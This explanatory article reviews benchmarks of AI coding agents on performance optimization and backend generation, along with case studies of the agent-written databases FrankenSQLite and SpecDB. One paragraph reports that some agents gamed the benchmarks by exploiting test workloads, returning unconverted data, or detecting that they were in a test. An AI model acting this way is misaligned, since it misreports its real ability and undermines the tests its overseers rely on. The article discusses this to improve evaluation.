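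The newest GSO scores are in Stanford AIMS Lab's *GSO*, a collection of results for individual tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 45 of the 102 tasks (44.1%) and GPT-5.5 solved 41 (40.2%). Some of the lab's other scores are higher than the leaderboard's, apparently because the lab leaves out tasks with no recorded result. For example, GPT-5.2's 28 successes are 32.2% of 87 tasks but 27.5% of 102. The collection does not include GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 or their successors, so its scores probably understate what agents could do in December 2026.

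### Replaying the reference patches on other machines

All these comparisons assume that the expert's patch speeds up the code. Chen and colleagues checked this by rerunning all 740 reference patches on four types of Google Cloud server, with Intel and AMD processors introduced between 2019 and 2025. They replayed each patch 12 times, three on each server type, and then applied each benchmark's original rule for accepting a task.

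| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference faster than original in all 12 replays | Task still valid in all 12 replays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSO | 102 | 91 | 39 |
| SWE-Perf | 140 | 48 | 11 |
| SWE-fficiency | 498 | 470 | 411 |

SWE-Perf fared worst because its experts' gains were tiny on the tests it used. The benchmark counts only the part of a gain that a statistical test supports, and in the replays the median counted gain was a 0.03% reduction in running time. Results for the same patch typically varied by 1.4 percentage points between replays. With a target so close to zero, an agent can match the expert by leaving the code unchanged, so SWE-Perf scores are weak evidence of skill at optimization.

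GSO's drop from 91 tasks to 39 is less damaging than it looks, because its rule generally requires a speedup of at least 1.2 on every selected test. A patch that makes the code 1.5 times faster on one test and 1.15 times faster on another can fail. The median GSO patch still cut running time by 54%. However, the size of the expert's speedup depends on the machine, so an agent that comes close to it may pass on one machine and fail on another.

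Small gaps on the GSO leaderboard therefore mean little. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are four tasks apart, while 63 tasks failed the validity rule in at least one replay. With 102 tasks, chance also gives each score a standard error of about five percentage points. The rise from under 5% to 44% in about a year is much too large to explain this way. SWE-fficiency's targets held up well, so the main problem with its leaderboard is the scoring formula.

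### Where agents fall short

Optimization starts with finding the code that takes the time. In Ma and colleagues' tests of 2025 models, more than 68% of the experts' gains came from functions that the agents never edited. Often the agent worked on a function deep in the program, while the expert changed the function that called it and avoided much of the work. There may be several ways to make a workload faster, so editing a different function is not necessarily a mistake, but in these tests it usually left a large gain unused.

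Agents also misunderstood why code was slow. Shetty and colleagues saw some try to run Python operations in parallel, which was useless because Python's global lock normally lets only one thread execute Python code at a time. In another case, OpenAI's o4-mini tried to speed up the image library Pillow by adding compiler options, but Pillow's normal build was already optimized. The human expert had instead rewritten the slow routine with processor instructions that handle several pixels at once.

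Many agents stopped after a small gain. When agents in SWE-fficiency fell short of the expert, they had typically used only 30 to 50 of their 100 actions. In one task, the original code compared values in a pandas column and converted the results into general Python objects, which are slow to process. The expert avoided this conversion and made the workload 20.5 times faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a shortcut that worked only for columns with no missing values and made the workload 2.3 times faster, a speedup ratio of about 0.11.

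Shortcuts like this help only under certain conditions, and some worked only under much narrower ones. A few agents wrote patches that exploited properties of the test workload, or that returned the original data where pandas should have returned a computed result. During early trials of SWE-fficiency, some agents inspected the running program to detect that they were in a test, so Ma and colleagues added checks against this. GSO's leaderboard now has a second score that penalizes such tricks. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark with hidden correctness tests, also reports that some large speedups came from exploiting the test, and concludes that raw speedup is an unsafe score.

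Agents also struggled with low-level code. In one GSO task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to process several pixels at once in Pillow, but its code accessed memory unsafely at the edges of images and crashed. Agents did better when the main problem was an inefficient algorithm in Python. Pillow counted the frames in an image file by loading them one after another, and the work grew with the square of the number of frames. o4-mini's version followed the file's internal references from frame to frame without decoding the frames, so the work grew only in proportion to their number, and the test ran about 4.2 times faster.

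Those failures come from older models, and some have become less common. In a winter 2025 update, the GSO team reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to solve 25% of the tasks. The newest models tried more approaches early, tested them in shorter cycles and analyzed algorithmic complexity more before changing the code.

Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that choosing the wrong approach is no longer the main obstacle. They looked at ten public submissions, each from an agent using a different model, on the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had passed every replay. At least one agent matched or beat the expert on 384 tasks, and at least one beat the original code on 449. On the 66 tasks where no agent matched the expert, the best patch typically reached 85% to 88% of the expert's speedup. About half of those patches used the same broad kind of optimization as the expert,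 so the agents often had a good idea but did not apply it widely or carefully enough.

Taking the best of ten patches makes any single agent look better than it is. But a team with a realistic workload and good correctness tests can do the same by running several agents and keeping the fastest correct patch. Shetty and colleagues found this a better use of computing time than letting one agent work longer. Eight attempts of 50 steps each solved more GSO tasks than one attempt of 400 steps.

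### Larger programs and longer tasks

Two benchmarks from late 2026 require more than a single patch to a library. *Accelerate Bench* (November 2026) has 32 tasks based on scientific applications and supercomputing competitions. It compares 16 agents, each a pairing of a model with the software that runs it. The two leading agents each at least doubled the speed of 22 or more programs, while the other 14 did so for between 8 and 17. Those 14 agents produced 412 correct programs, or 92% of the possible total, but 125 of these were less than 1.25 times as fast as the original.

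The benchmark also shows why large programs are difficult to optimize one change at a time. In one case, a change gave a speedup of 1.01 by itself but 6.4 when the program also contained a second change. An agent that tested the first change alone would probably have discarded it. Depending on build and runtime settings, the same source code ran between 0.29 and 2.12 times as fast as the original.

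FrontierSWE v2, released in September 2026, gives agents up to 20 hours per task. It has 34 tasks in performance engineering, implementation, scientific computing, visual reasoning and AI research, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*. Each model attempts every task five times, and the main score is the average of all attempts, each graded from 0 to 100%. A model could raise this average by improving at visual reasoning alone, so the separate performance score is the relevant one here. The benchmark also reports the best and worst of the five attempts, which matters to a team that can run only one.

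The AI company Prime Intellect helped build one of the performance tasks in the FrontierSWE benchmark. In this task, the agent has to speed up a language model inside an inference engine, the software that runs such models for users. The task resembles systems work at an AI company because the agent has to improve the whole path from request to answer. On the benchmark's first version, agents worked for an average of 11 hours per task and solved almost none of them.

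### Optimizing on request and writing scalable code unasked

The prompts in all these benchmarks request faster code. Epoch AI's *GSO* page gives that benchmark's full prompt, which tells the agent to explore the repository, write a script that times the example, edit the code and rerun the script. It also warns the agent not to tune the code for the example's specific inputs. An agent that has to add an order page to a shop's backend usually gets no slow workload and no speed target. With only a few orders in the test database, nothing prompts it to notice an N+1 loop.

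A high GSO score shows that a model can improve code already known to be slow, but not how often the model writes slow code itself. A low score is equally weak evidence that it writes slow code, because matching a specialist's work on NumPy is much harder than avoiding an N+1 loop. PerfArena's prompts did not mention speed, so its results are better evidence of how models write code by default, but only for small programs. A direct test would have the same agent build the same backend feature with and without a stated performance requirement, then put both versions under the same load.

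The software in these benchmarks also differs from most backends. GSO and SWE-fficiency mainly use libraries that run on one machine. *FormulaCode* (2026), a larger benchmark with 957 tasks, covers scientific Python libraries and leaves out web frameworks and distributed systems. SWE-fficiency times only one workload per task, and GSO combines its different inputs into one score, so neither shows how running time grows with the amount of data. *SWE-Opt* points out that such scores can hide the fact that a patch helps at one data size and hurts at another.

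*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) comes closer to backend work, with 65 tasks based on open-source microservice systems, applications made up of small servers that call each other. The researchers put performance faults into the code and measured latency under a scripted workload. The agent is still told to make the system faster. Chen and colleagues note that engineers in production usually first have to work out from traces and latency reports which part of a large system is worth changing.

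## Tests of complete generated backends

Most benchmarks of generated backends test whether an agent can build a working server, not whether the server stays fast under load. They are still relevant because they show how well agents handle databases, where N+1 queries and missing indexes arise.

### How the tests work

The agent starts from a specification, usually a file in the standard OpenAPI format, which lists every address the server must answer, the data each request may carry and the form of each reply. The agent writes the server inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. The benchmark then starts the server, usually in a fresh container, and sends it HTTP requests like those a browser or phone app would send.

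For a blogging site, the requests might register a user, publish an article, mark it as a favorite and fetch it again. The test checks each reply's status code and fields, including whether the article's "favorited" field has changed from false to true. Because the test examines only the replies, it works on a backend written in any programming language and with any internal design.

BaxBench (Vero et al., 2025) was an early benchmark of this kind. It ran functional and security tests on backends that models wrote in several languages and frameworks. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) point out in *Constraint decay* that BaxBench covered only single-file programs that models wrote in direct response to a prompt. Newer benchmarks test coding agents on multi-file servers.

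### Structural requirements added step by step

Dente and colleagues tested whether agents still build a working server when the prompt also prescribes its internal structure. Every task used the interface of Conduit, a demo blogging application with 19 operations on articles, comments, users, profiles and tags. In 80 tasks, the agent built the whole server from an empty folder. The prompt named one of eight web frameworks, which are libraries that receive requests and pass them to the right code. Flask, FastAPI, Django and aiohttp are for Python, while Express, Fastify, Hono and Koa are for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers.

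The baseline prompt required nothing else. Other prompts added one, two or all three of these requirements:

- an architecture with four layers, each in its own folder, in which lower layers may not depend on higher ones
- a particular database, either PostgreSQL or SQLite
- a particular ORM, either SQLAlchemy for Python or Sequelize for Node.js

Every server received the same 32 requests, with 291 checks on the replies. Scripts also scanned the code for the required structure, and a server that lacked it scored zero.

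The table shows the eight pairings of model and agent program that passed more than half of the checks at baseline. The last two columns count only servers that passed every check and met every structural requirement.

| Model and agent program | Checks passed, baseline | Checks passed, all requirements | Fully correct, baseline | Fully correct, all requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5, OpenHands | 95.6% | 78.6% | 41.7% | 8.3% |
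| MiniMax-M2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 88.6% | 58.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 46.1% | 45.8% | 6.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5, Mini-SWE-Agent | 85.4% | 53.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.2, Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 48.0% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands | 73.0% | 27.6% | 45.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, OpenHands | 65.8% | 52.2% | 62.5% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5-mini, Mini-SWE-Agent | 51.7% | 23.7% | 25.0% | 4.2% |

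With all three requirements, the share of checks these pairings passed fell by an average of 30 percentage points from baseline. The best rate of fully correct servers fell from 67% to 33%. Without the penalty for breaking structural rules, the average drop was still about 28 points, so most of it came from servers that behaved wrongly.

The individual figures are less certain than the overall decline. To save money, the researchers ran MiniMax-M2.5, Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-5.2 on only four tasks per level, three times each, so Kimi-K2.5's 33.3% is four correct servers out of 12. GPT-5.2 passed 27% of the checks with two requirements and 48% with three, probably because of chance or the choice of tasks. All these models are well behind the frontier models of December 2026.

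Requiring a database lowered the share of passed checks the most, by about 19 points for PostgreSQL and 14 for SQLite. Requiring the layered architecture lowered it by 9 points, and requiring an ORM by less than 2. One likely reason for the large database effect is that the baseline prompt does not require a database, so the easiest way to pass its tests is to keep the articles in the program's memory. In production, such a server would lose its data at every restart, and it could not be spread across more machines because a second copy would not have the articles stored by the first.

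In 20 further tasks, Dente and colleagues removed a feature, such as comments, from an existing Conduit server and had agents restore it. The missing code ranged from 161 to 2,604 lines. GPT-5.2 with OpenHands did best, completing 55% of the tasks. GPT-5-mini completed 48% with OpenHands but only 15% with Mini-SWE-Agent, so the agent program can matter as much as the model. Success rates were higher than for new servers with all three requirements, although each task covered only part of the application. *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?* (2026) instead found that test pass rates were 34 points higher when agents started from a clean state than when they worked incrementally.

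### Flask, FastAPI and Django

The choice of framework also made a large difference. Servers passed 49% of the checks in Flask, 25% in Django and 24% in FastAPI, averaged over three models, both agent programs and all levels. Flask leaves the programmer to write most behavior explicitly. Django finds and connects parts of a program by convention, and FastAPI checks incoming data automatically from the types declared in the code. Dente and colleagues attribute the lower scores to this implicit behavior, which an agent has to know about because its own code doesn't show it.

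Fastify rejected POST requests with an empty body by default, which caused half of the errors in MiniMax-M2.5's servers that started but behaved incorrectly. The gap between frameworks also depended on the model and agent program. GPT-5-mini with OpenHands passed 73% of the checks in Flask and 67% in Django, but only 25% in FastAPI. Qwen3-Coder-Next with Mini-SWE-Agent passed 63% in FastAPI.

### Errors in the data layer

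The researchers examined 222 failed runs by Qwen3-Coder-Next and MiniMax-M2.5. GPT-5.2 sorted them by cause, and its labels matched a researcher's in 49 of 50 sampled cases. In 157 of the runs, the server started but behaved incorrectly. About 45% of these failures, or about 32% of all the failed runs, came from the data layer, the code that reads and writes the database.

The data-layer errors were of two kinds. In a query-composition defect, the query runs but returns the wrong rows. Suppose a server has to list 20 articles with their tags and uses this query:

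```sql
SELECT a.id, a.title, t.name
FROM articles a
JOIN article_tags t ON t.article_id = a.id
LIMIT 20;
```

The join produces one row for each article-tag pair, so an article with three tags takes up three of the 20 rows, and an article without tags is left out. A correct version selects 20 articles first and then fetches their tags.

In an ORM runtime violation, the idea behind the query is right but the program uses the library incorrectly and crashes. This Python code uses SQLAlchemy to find an article's author:

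```python
with Session(engine) as session:
    article = session.get(Article, 1)
return article.author.username
```

As with the customer names on the order page, SQLAlchemy by default queries the author only when the program reads `article.author`. Here the program has already closed the session, its connection to the database, so the library raises an error and the user gets no article.

Moving the last line inside the session fixes the crash. But when the code lists articles by different authors, this fix creates an N+1 loop. Loading the authors along with the articles avoids both problems. Both fixes return the same reply, so a functional test would lead the agent to fix the crash but not to choose the faster fix.

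### BackendForge

*BACKENDFORGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger services. It rewrote 56 open-source applications, including online shops, forums and budgeting tools, as new specifications so that an agent could not simply copy the original code. The specifications contain 2,345 operations, about 42 per task, compared with 19 in Conduit. Agents had to write the services in Python but could choose the framework and database.

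The first version of the benchmark had 7,250 tests. To find gaps in them, one AI agent proposed further tests and ran them against a reference server. If the server failed a test, a second agent checked that the specification required the behavior. For example, a server might answer a request to delete a missing item with either an error or a success code, so a test should require one of these only if the specification does. A third agent then repaired the server. This process added 640 tests, mostly on access rights, input validation, stored state and side effects.

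The table shows the share of tasks in which a service passed every test.

| Model | First tests | With the added tests | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.4% | 28.6% | $3.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.9% | 17.9% | $5.55 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.4% | 5.4% | $2.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.3% | 3.6% | $2.76 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (maximum effort) | 32.1% | 3.6% | $0.09 |
| GLM 5.1 | 26.8% | 3.6% | $1.31 |
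| Kimi K2.6 | 39.3% | 1.8% | $0.77 |

The number of tests rose by only 9%, but GPT-5.5's success rate fell by almost half. Such falls are likely because a service must pass every test to succeed. Each task has about 141 tests, so a service with an independent 99% chance of passing each one would pass them all only 24% of the time (0.99^141). The added tests were also unusually hard for models, since each had exposed a mistake in a server that an AI agent wrote. A model can therefore get a low score even if most of each service it writes works.

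Limited feedback helped somewhat. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved two tasks in the main experiment and seven when it could run the hidden tests during development. The test results showed only whether its service passed and, if not, at which stage it failed. In one task, it submitted its service despite receiving nine failures.

### ABC-Bench

*ABC-Bench* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on existing backends instead of having them build new ones. In each task, the code behind a group of operations has been removed from an open-source project, and the agent has to restore it. The benchmark has 224 tasks in eight languages and 19 frameworks. In 92 of them, the agent also has to set up the software environment so that the server can start in a container.

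| Model | Tasks solved, average of three attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 50.1% |
| GPT-5 | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 43.1% |
| GLM 4.7 | 40.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.3% |

Many failures came from servers that didn't start rather than from errors in backend logic. In the 92 setup tasks, fewer than half of the servers written by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 started, but over 80% of those that started passed their tests. About 78% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's servers started, which explains much of its lead on these tasks. The agent program also affected the results. GPT-5 solved about half of the benchmark's tasks with OpenHands and under 20% with mini-SWE-agent.

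Yang and colleagues call Rust an extreme weak spot because DeepSeek-V3.2 and several other models solved none of the Rust tasks. The published percentages imply that the benchmark has only four such tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how well models write Rust.

### What functional tests leave out

BaxBench, ABC-Bench, BackendForge and the *Constraint decay* tests do not score latency, count database queries, send many requests at once or fill the database with large amounts of data. Guo and colleagues say their benchmark excludes performance engineering, and they instruct the test-writing agent to avoid arbitrary assumptions about timing. Leaving out timing makes the results repeatable, because functional replies should stay the same from run to run even though response times vary.

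These benchmarks therefore give only indirect evidence about scalability. If a test requests the first page of a list and checks that 20 items come back, a server can pass even if it reads a million rows and discards all but 20, while a server that reads only 20 rows through an index can fail because it misspells a field name. The data-layer errors are more informative, because an agent that often gets joins and ORM sessions wrong is unlikely to be careful about how many queries it runs, but nobody measured both the errors and the query counts on the same servers.

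### Generated servers under simultaneous requests

Two newer benchmarks do put agent-built servers under some form of load. *EngramBench* (Tan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) has agents build business systems with a web interface and a PostgreSQL database, starting from about 620 lines of code. Hidden tests cover concurrency, performance and crash recovery.

In one task, the agent builds a service that reserves limited capacity. The test sends 64 identical requests at the same time to several copies of the server, and the database must end up with exactly one reservation. A simple implementation checks whether the reservation exists and, if not, creates it. That works when requests arrive one by one, but several simultaneous requests can make the check before any of them has created the reservation, which leaves duplicates in the database.

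GPT-5.5 at medium effort passed 47% of the hidden checks over 12 runs on four tasks, and 48% on the reservation task. The scores do not separate concurrency and performance from other requirements, so it is unclear how many services failed because of load. The 64-request test checks only whether the result is correct, not how long the replies take.

The development logs contain one clear failure at scale. An agent built a job queue in which a worker claims a job for a limited time, so that another worker can take over if the first crashes. In a test with 2,000 expired claims, the system recovered only 572. After the agent changed the code to save results in batches and let workers skip rows that others had locked, the system recovered all 2,000. The test's own query also needed fixing because a join had produced duplicates, much like the article query above.

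*ServerBench* (2026) uses a fuller load test, but for a special kind of backend, a server that runs a language model for many users. The agent receives a minimal server, the model's weights and tools that measure latency and throughput. It decides which experiments to run, and the last version it publishes before time runs out becomes its submission. The benchmark runs a stated number of sessions at once and scores the value of the requests that meet latency targets, relative to cost. It reports 90th-percentile times for the first piece of the answer and for each later piece. The agent knows in advance how performance will be tested, so a good score would show that it can design for a stated load, but not that it would do so unasked.

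### Load tests of existing microservices

The most detailed load-test results come from MicroPerf-Bench, the set of deliberately slowed microservice systems in *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization*. The agents did not write these systems, but the systems have typical backend faults, such as services that exchange too many small messages or depend on one shared database. An agent's score is the percentage of the added average latency that it removes, which works like PerfCodeBench's score but on a scale from 0 to 100. A change that breaks a functional test, or gains speed by removing security checks or logging, scores zero.

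The researchers combined three models (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) with three agent programs and ran each combination three times on all 65 tasks. GLM-5.2 with OpenHands had the highest average score, 42.0. Across all 1,755 runs, 44% reduced latency and 17% restored it fully. Almost half of the runs that scored zero produced correct, permitted code that made the system no faster.

In one such run, DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked on a media-review system in which every request had to wait for a single lock before reading five cached values. The agent merged seven calls between services into one, a reasonable improvement, but it judged the five reads "cheap" and left them alone. The reads were fast when requests came one at a time. Under simultaneous requests, the queue for the lock had raised latency 141-fold, and latency remained almost six seconds after the agent's change.

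The agents could run the load test themselves, but their instructions did not tell them to measure anything. When the researchers gave Qwen3.7-Max in Claude Code a tool for load testing, profiling and tracing requests between services, its average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7. The tool was tested in only one run, and scores fell on two of the seven systems, but the gain was well above the variation between the earlier runs. On a hotel-booking system, the agent had scored 0, 0 and 75.3 without the tool. When it had the tool, it measured 22.2 seconds with the shared-database fault present and 10.8 ms with the fault removed. It repaired that fault first and scored 88.8.

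The seven human-written open-source systems had similar problems before the experiment began. To create a clean starting point, three experienced engineers reviewed them and fixed 15 defects, including N+1 queries and missing indexes.

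## Systems software written by models: two databases and a regex engine

A missing index slows only the application that needs it, but a database engine that ignores its indexes slows every application that runs on it, and the programmers of those applications can do little about it. During 2026, coding agents wrote two relational databases and a regular-expression engine, and people compared each with established human-written software. Three cases are too few to show how often agents fail at such work, but the published accounts link the results to particular decisions in the code or the testing, which benchmark scores rarely do.

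### A rewrite of SQLite in Rust

In early March 2026, a developer who posts as KatanaLarp compared SQLite, which is written in C, with a Rust rewrite generated by AI models. The rewrite has about 576,000 lines, compiles, passes its own tests, and can read and write SQLite's files. KatanaLarp timed lookups by primary key, the column that uniquely identifies each row, on a table of 100 rows. SQLite took 0.09 ms for the whole test and the rewrite took 1,815 ms, 20,171 times as long.

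A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, identified the rewrite as FrankenSQLite, an open-source project. Readers in an earlier thread on the site had found it hard to tell how much of the project worked, and one called the code half implemented. It is unclear which models wrote the code, so the result isn't evidence about any particular model.

The slow lookup begins with an ordinary table declaration, such as this one:

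```sql
CREATE TABLE customers (id INTEGER PRIMARY KEY, name TEXT);
SELECT name FROM customers WHERE id = 42;
```

SQLite keeps the rows of such a table in a B-tree, sorted by an internal number called the rowid. According to SQLite's documentation, a column declared as INTEGER PRIMARY KEY becomes another name for the rowid, so the table needs no separate index on `id`. To find customer 42, SQLite searches the tree directly for rowid 42.

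FrankenSQLite had nearly all the parts for this, but they did not connect:

1. When it read the declaration, it set a flag on the `id` column, `is_ipk`, to record that the column was an integer primary key.
2. Its storage code contained a working B-tree search.
3. The query planner, which chooses how to run each query, had to decide whether a condition referred to the rowid. It compared the column's name with three fixed names, `rowid`, `_rowid_` and `oid`, and never checked the flag.
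4. Since `id` is not one of those names, the planner treated it as an ordinary column without an index and chose a full table scan.

The same query with `rowid` in place of `id` would have passed the name check, but almost nobody writes queries that way, because people declare a primary key so they can use its name.

Functional tests could not catch this, because a scan finds the same row as a search.

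KatanaLarp found a second group of problems in the work surrounding each query. A database syncs by making the operating system write data to the storage device and waiting until it finishes, so that a saved change survives a power failure. FrankenSQLite did a full sync after every statement that was not part of a larger transaction, so 100 separate inserts caused 100 syncs. SQLite also saves such statements one at a time, but it normally uses a faster kind of sync that skips unneeded file details. FrankenSQLite also copied a query's parsed form each time it was reused, copied a whole 4 kB page on each read, and reloaded the table descriptions after each commit.

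Each of these choices is easy to defend by itself. A full sync is the safest kind, and copying data is the simplest way to satisfy Rust's rules about sharing it. They become a problem because a database repeats them for every query.

### How much of the gap comes from the scan

The table scan alone doesn't explain the 20,171-fold gap, although KatanaLarp presented it as the explanation. The benchmark made 100 lookups in a table of 100 rows, so the scans compared 10,000 rows in total. A binary search needs about seven steps per lookup, or 700 for all 100. The scans therefore did about 14 times as much work, which leaves a factor of about 1,400 unexplained.

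The absolute times lead to the same conclusion. Each lookup took about 18 ms, or 180 microseconds per row scanned. Comparing two integers takes a few nanoseconds, so nearly all the time must have gone into copying, reloading and other overhead, though the total does not show how much each contributed.

Even if repairing the planner had cut each lookup from 100 rows to one, and the time had fallen by the same factor, a lookup would still have taken about 200 times as long as SQLite's. At this table size, FrankenSQLite was slow mainly because of a large constant overhead.

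The balance changes as the table grows:

| Rows in the table | Rows scanned per lookup | Steps in a binary search | Extra work caused by the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 7 | 14 times |
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 14 | 1,400 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 50,000 times |

If the overhead stayed at a factor of 1,400, the scan would become the larger problem at around 20,000 rows. With a million rows, the scan would make lookups too slow to be usable even in an engine with no other defects. KatanaLarp was right that the planner's mistake is serious, but a benchmark with 100 rows is poor evidence of that. Timing the lookup at two or three table sizes would have separated the effects of the two defects.

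The programmers on Hacker News disagreed about whether the agent was to blame. One thought it unfair to judge the code by a requirement that might not have been in the prompt, and guessed that one sentence asking for equivalent performance would have produced better results. Another replied that good engineers meet many such requirements without being told, and that people should admit agents' failure to do so is a limitation. A third asked why the project didn't run a benchmark every night.

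The first objection is weak for this project, because anyone who replaces SQLite will expect roughly SQLite's speed, and the original was available for comparison. But the objection does limit what we can conclude. FrankenSQLite shows what can happen when nobody makes an agent measure speed, but it provides little evidence of what the same agent could have done with a speed target.

Development has continued, and docs.rs listed version 0.4.4 of the package by the end of May 2026 (*fsqlite 0.4.4*). It is unclear whether that version still scans the table.

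### SpecDB, a database generated for one workload

Another agent-written database did have a speed target, and it turned out much better. *SPECDB* (Lou, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that used Claude Opus 4.7 to generate a database for one workload. The database has 23,779 lines of Rust, compared with 144,325 lines for SQLite and 813,802 for PostgreSQL by the same count. FrankenSQLite is about four times the size of SQLite, although KatanaLarp may have counted lines differently.

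Lou and colleagues expected an agent to choose poor algorithms if it relied only on its own knowledge, so they had it use designs from existing databases. Agents first read the source code of nine open-source databases, including PostgreSQL, MySQL and SQLite, and recorded the designs each uses for storage, indexing, locking, recovery and other functions. For a given workload, an agent then selects a compatible set of these designs. The database in the paper uses 69 designs, mostly from PostgreSQL.

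Other agents then write the selected parts, starting with those the rest depend on. For each part, one agent writes the code, a second tests it, and a third connects it to the path that real queries take. When Lou and colleagues left out the third agent, they got parts that compiled but that no query ever reached. FrankenSQLite's unused tree search is the same kind of failure.

Some pairs of parts need to be designed together because they share a rule that neither can enforce alone. For example, a database logs each change before it updates the table, so that it can recover after a crash. The code that manages memory must therefore not write a changed page to disk until the matching log entry is safely stored. The system marks such pairs and treats connected pairs as a unit.

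The database passed all the tests when the agents finished building it, but it still failed under a realistic workload. In the next and longest phase, the agent repeatedly ran a benchmark, looked for the cause of an error or a slow transaction, and changed the code. It could consult the source code of the nine databases for ideas.

Even designs that work well in established databases had to be measured in the new one. Copying the way PostgreSQL restarts a B-tree search after hitting a gap cut the average time of one transaction type from 51.4 ms to 31.9 ms. But the agent discarded two other borrowed designs. A MySQL rule for keeping index pages in memory raised that transaction's time from 33 ms to 39 ms, and a PostgreSQL technique intended to keep index entries valid after a cleanup made the database 11 to 14 times slower.

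Lou and colleagues also report that parts written without an existing example to copy were reliably correct in isolation but failed under concurrent load. The storage code, for example, kept no map of free space. Without one, code may have to search page after page for room, so inserts take longer as the table grows. The B-tree search code locked each node so strictly that contention forced readers to queue. The paper has no measurements comparing borrowed parts with parts written from scratch, so this is an account of the team's experience, though a believable one.

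### Why equal throughput means little here

Lou and colleagues compared the finished database with PostgreSQL 14.23 and MySQL 8.0.45 on TPC-C, a standard benchmark that simulates a wholesale supplier. Simulated users at terminals enter orders, record payments, and check orders and stock. The benchmark's score, tpmC, is the number of new orders processed per minute. All three databases ran for an hour without errors.

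| Database | New orders per minute, 1 warehouse | New orders per minute, 10 warehouses | All transactions per minute, 10 warehouses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDB | 13 | 130 | 288 |
| PostgreSQL | 13 | 128 | 288 |
| MySQL | 13 | 127 | 287 |

The scores are nearly identical because the simulated users spend almost all their time waiting. The benchmark's standard, published by the industry body TPC, gives each warehouse ten terminals. A user takes at least 18 seconds to type a new order and then thinks for an average of 12 seconds. The other transactions have shorter waits. The article *tpmC per Warehouse in TPC-C* calculates the limit for an infinitely fast database. A typical set of 100 transactions, 45 of them new orders, involves 2,099 seconds of waiting at one terminal. Ten terminals can therefore enter at most 12.86 new orders a minute on average, which matches the limit in the standard.

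Lou and colleagues used a slightly different mix of transactions, in which each user waits an average of 20.83 seconds per transaction. By the same calculation, the 100 users at ten warehouses can complete about 288 transactions a minute (100 × 60 / 20.83). PostgreSQL and SpecDB completed 288 and MySQL completed 287. A database that took one second per transaction would still have completed about 275.

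Lou and colleagues acknowledge that waiting limits the result at one warehouse, but they treat the result at ten as evidence that SpecDB matches the other two. Waiting also limits the result at ten, where the limit is ten times as high. SpecDB's lead over PostgreSQL was 74 new orders in an hour, out of about 7,700. Thinking times and the order of transactions are random, so a difference that small is probably due to chance.

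The load was also far too light to test how the databases handle simultaneous requests. SpecDB completed 4.8 transactions a second, each taking about 9 ms on average. By Little's law, it had only 0.04 transactions in progress on average, so it was idle for more than 95% of the hour. Transactions rarely overlapped, so locks could cause few delays.

The official benchmark includes these waits so that companies have to add warehouses, each with its own data and users, to raise their scores. *Brief summary of TPC-C* notes that the top results often use millions of warehouses. Researchers studying contention usually remove the waits, so a few warehouses are enough to keep a database busy. That version of the test would have been much more informative about SpecDB.

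### SpecDB's latency

The response times are more useful than the throughput because the waiting does not hide them. This table omits delivery requests, which all three databases acknowledged in under a millisecond on average.

| Transaction | SpecDB, mean at 1 and 10 warehouses | PostgreSQL, mean at 1 and 10 warehouses | SpecDB, 99th percentile at 10 | PostgreSQL, 99th percentile at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
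| New order | 13.7 ms, 12.3 ms | 14.8 ms, 13.1 ms | 66.1 ms | 19.2 ms |
| Payment | 5.6 ms, 5.5 ms | 6.6 ms, 5.3 ms | 11.1 ms | 8.1 ms |
| Order status | 7.1 ms, 16.3 ms | 7.3 ms, 10.8 ms | 34.0 ms | 18.7 ms |
| Stock level | 7.9 ms, 11.2 ms | 6.3 ms, 5.5 ms | 19.1 ms | 9.1 ms |

SpecDB was about as fast as PostgreSQL on new orders and payments, which make up 87% of the transactions. That is an achievement for generated code, and FrankenSQLite came nowhere near it. On the two kinds of transaction that only read data, SpecDB fell behind as the database grew. With ten times as much data, its average time for checking stock rose by 42%, while PostgreSQL's fell slightly. SpecDB's time for checking an order more than doubled, while PostgreSQL's rose by about half.

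Two sizes are too few to establish a growth rate, and the run with one warehouse included fewer than 100 transactions of each of these types. The increases are well below tenfold, so SpecDB was not simply scanning whole tables. A team planning to store a thousand warehouses would still want to know whether the increases continue at that size, but the published tests stop at ten.

SpecDB also had a higher 99th-percentile latency for new orders, more than three times PostgreSQL's, although its average was slightly lower. The slowest single order took 213 ms in PostgreSQL and 93 ms in SpecDB.

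MySQL was slower than both on new orders, at 28.6 ms, and on stock checks, at 33.9 ms. Lou and colleagues blame its stricter locking. That explanation is hard to believe at such a light load, especially since the typical stock check took about as long as the average. Occasional waits for locks would have made a few transactions very slow and left most of them fast.

The comparison also favors SpecDB because PostgreSQL and MySQL ran almost entirely on their default settings, while the agent had tuned SpecDB on TPC-C itself. The paper reports no crash test, though the TPC standard requires testers to crash the system under full load, restart it, and check that every confirmed order is still there. The test matters for a speed comparison because a database can save time by syncing data to disk later than it should.

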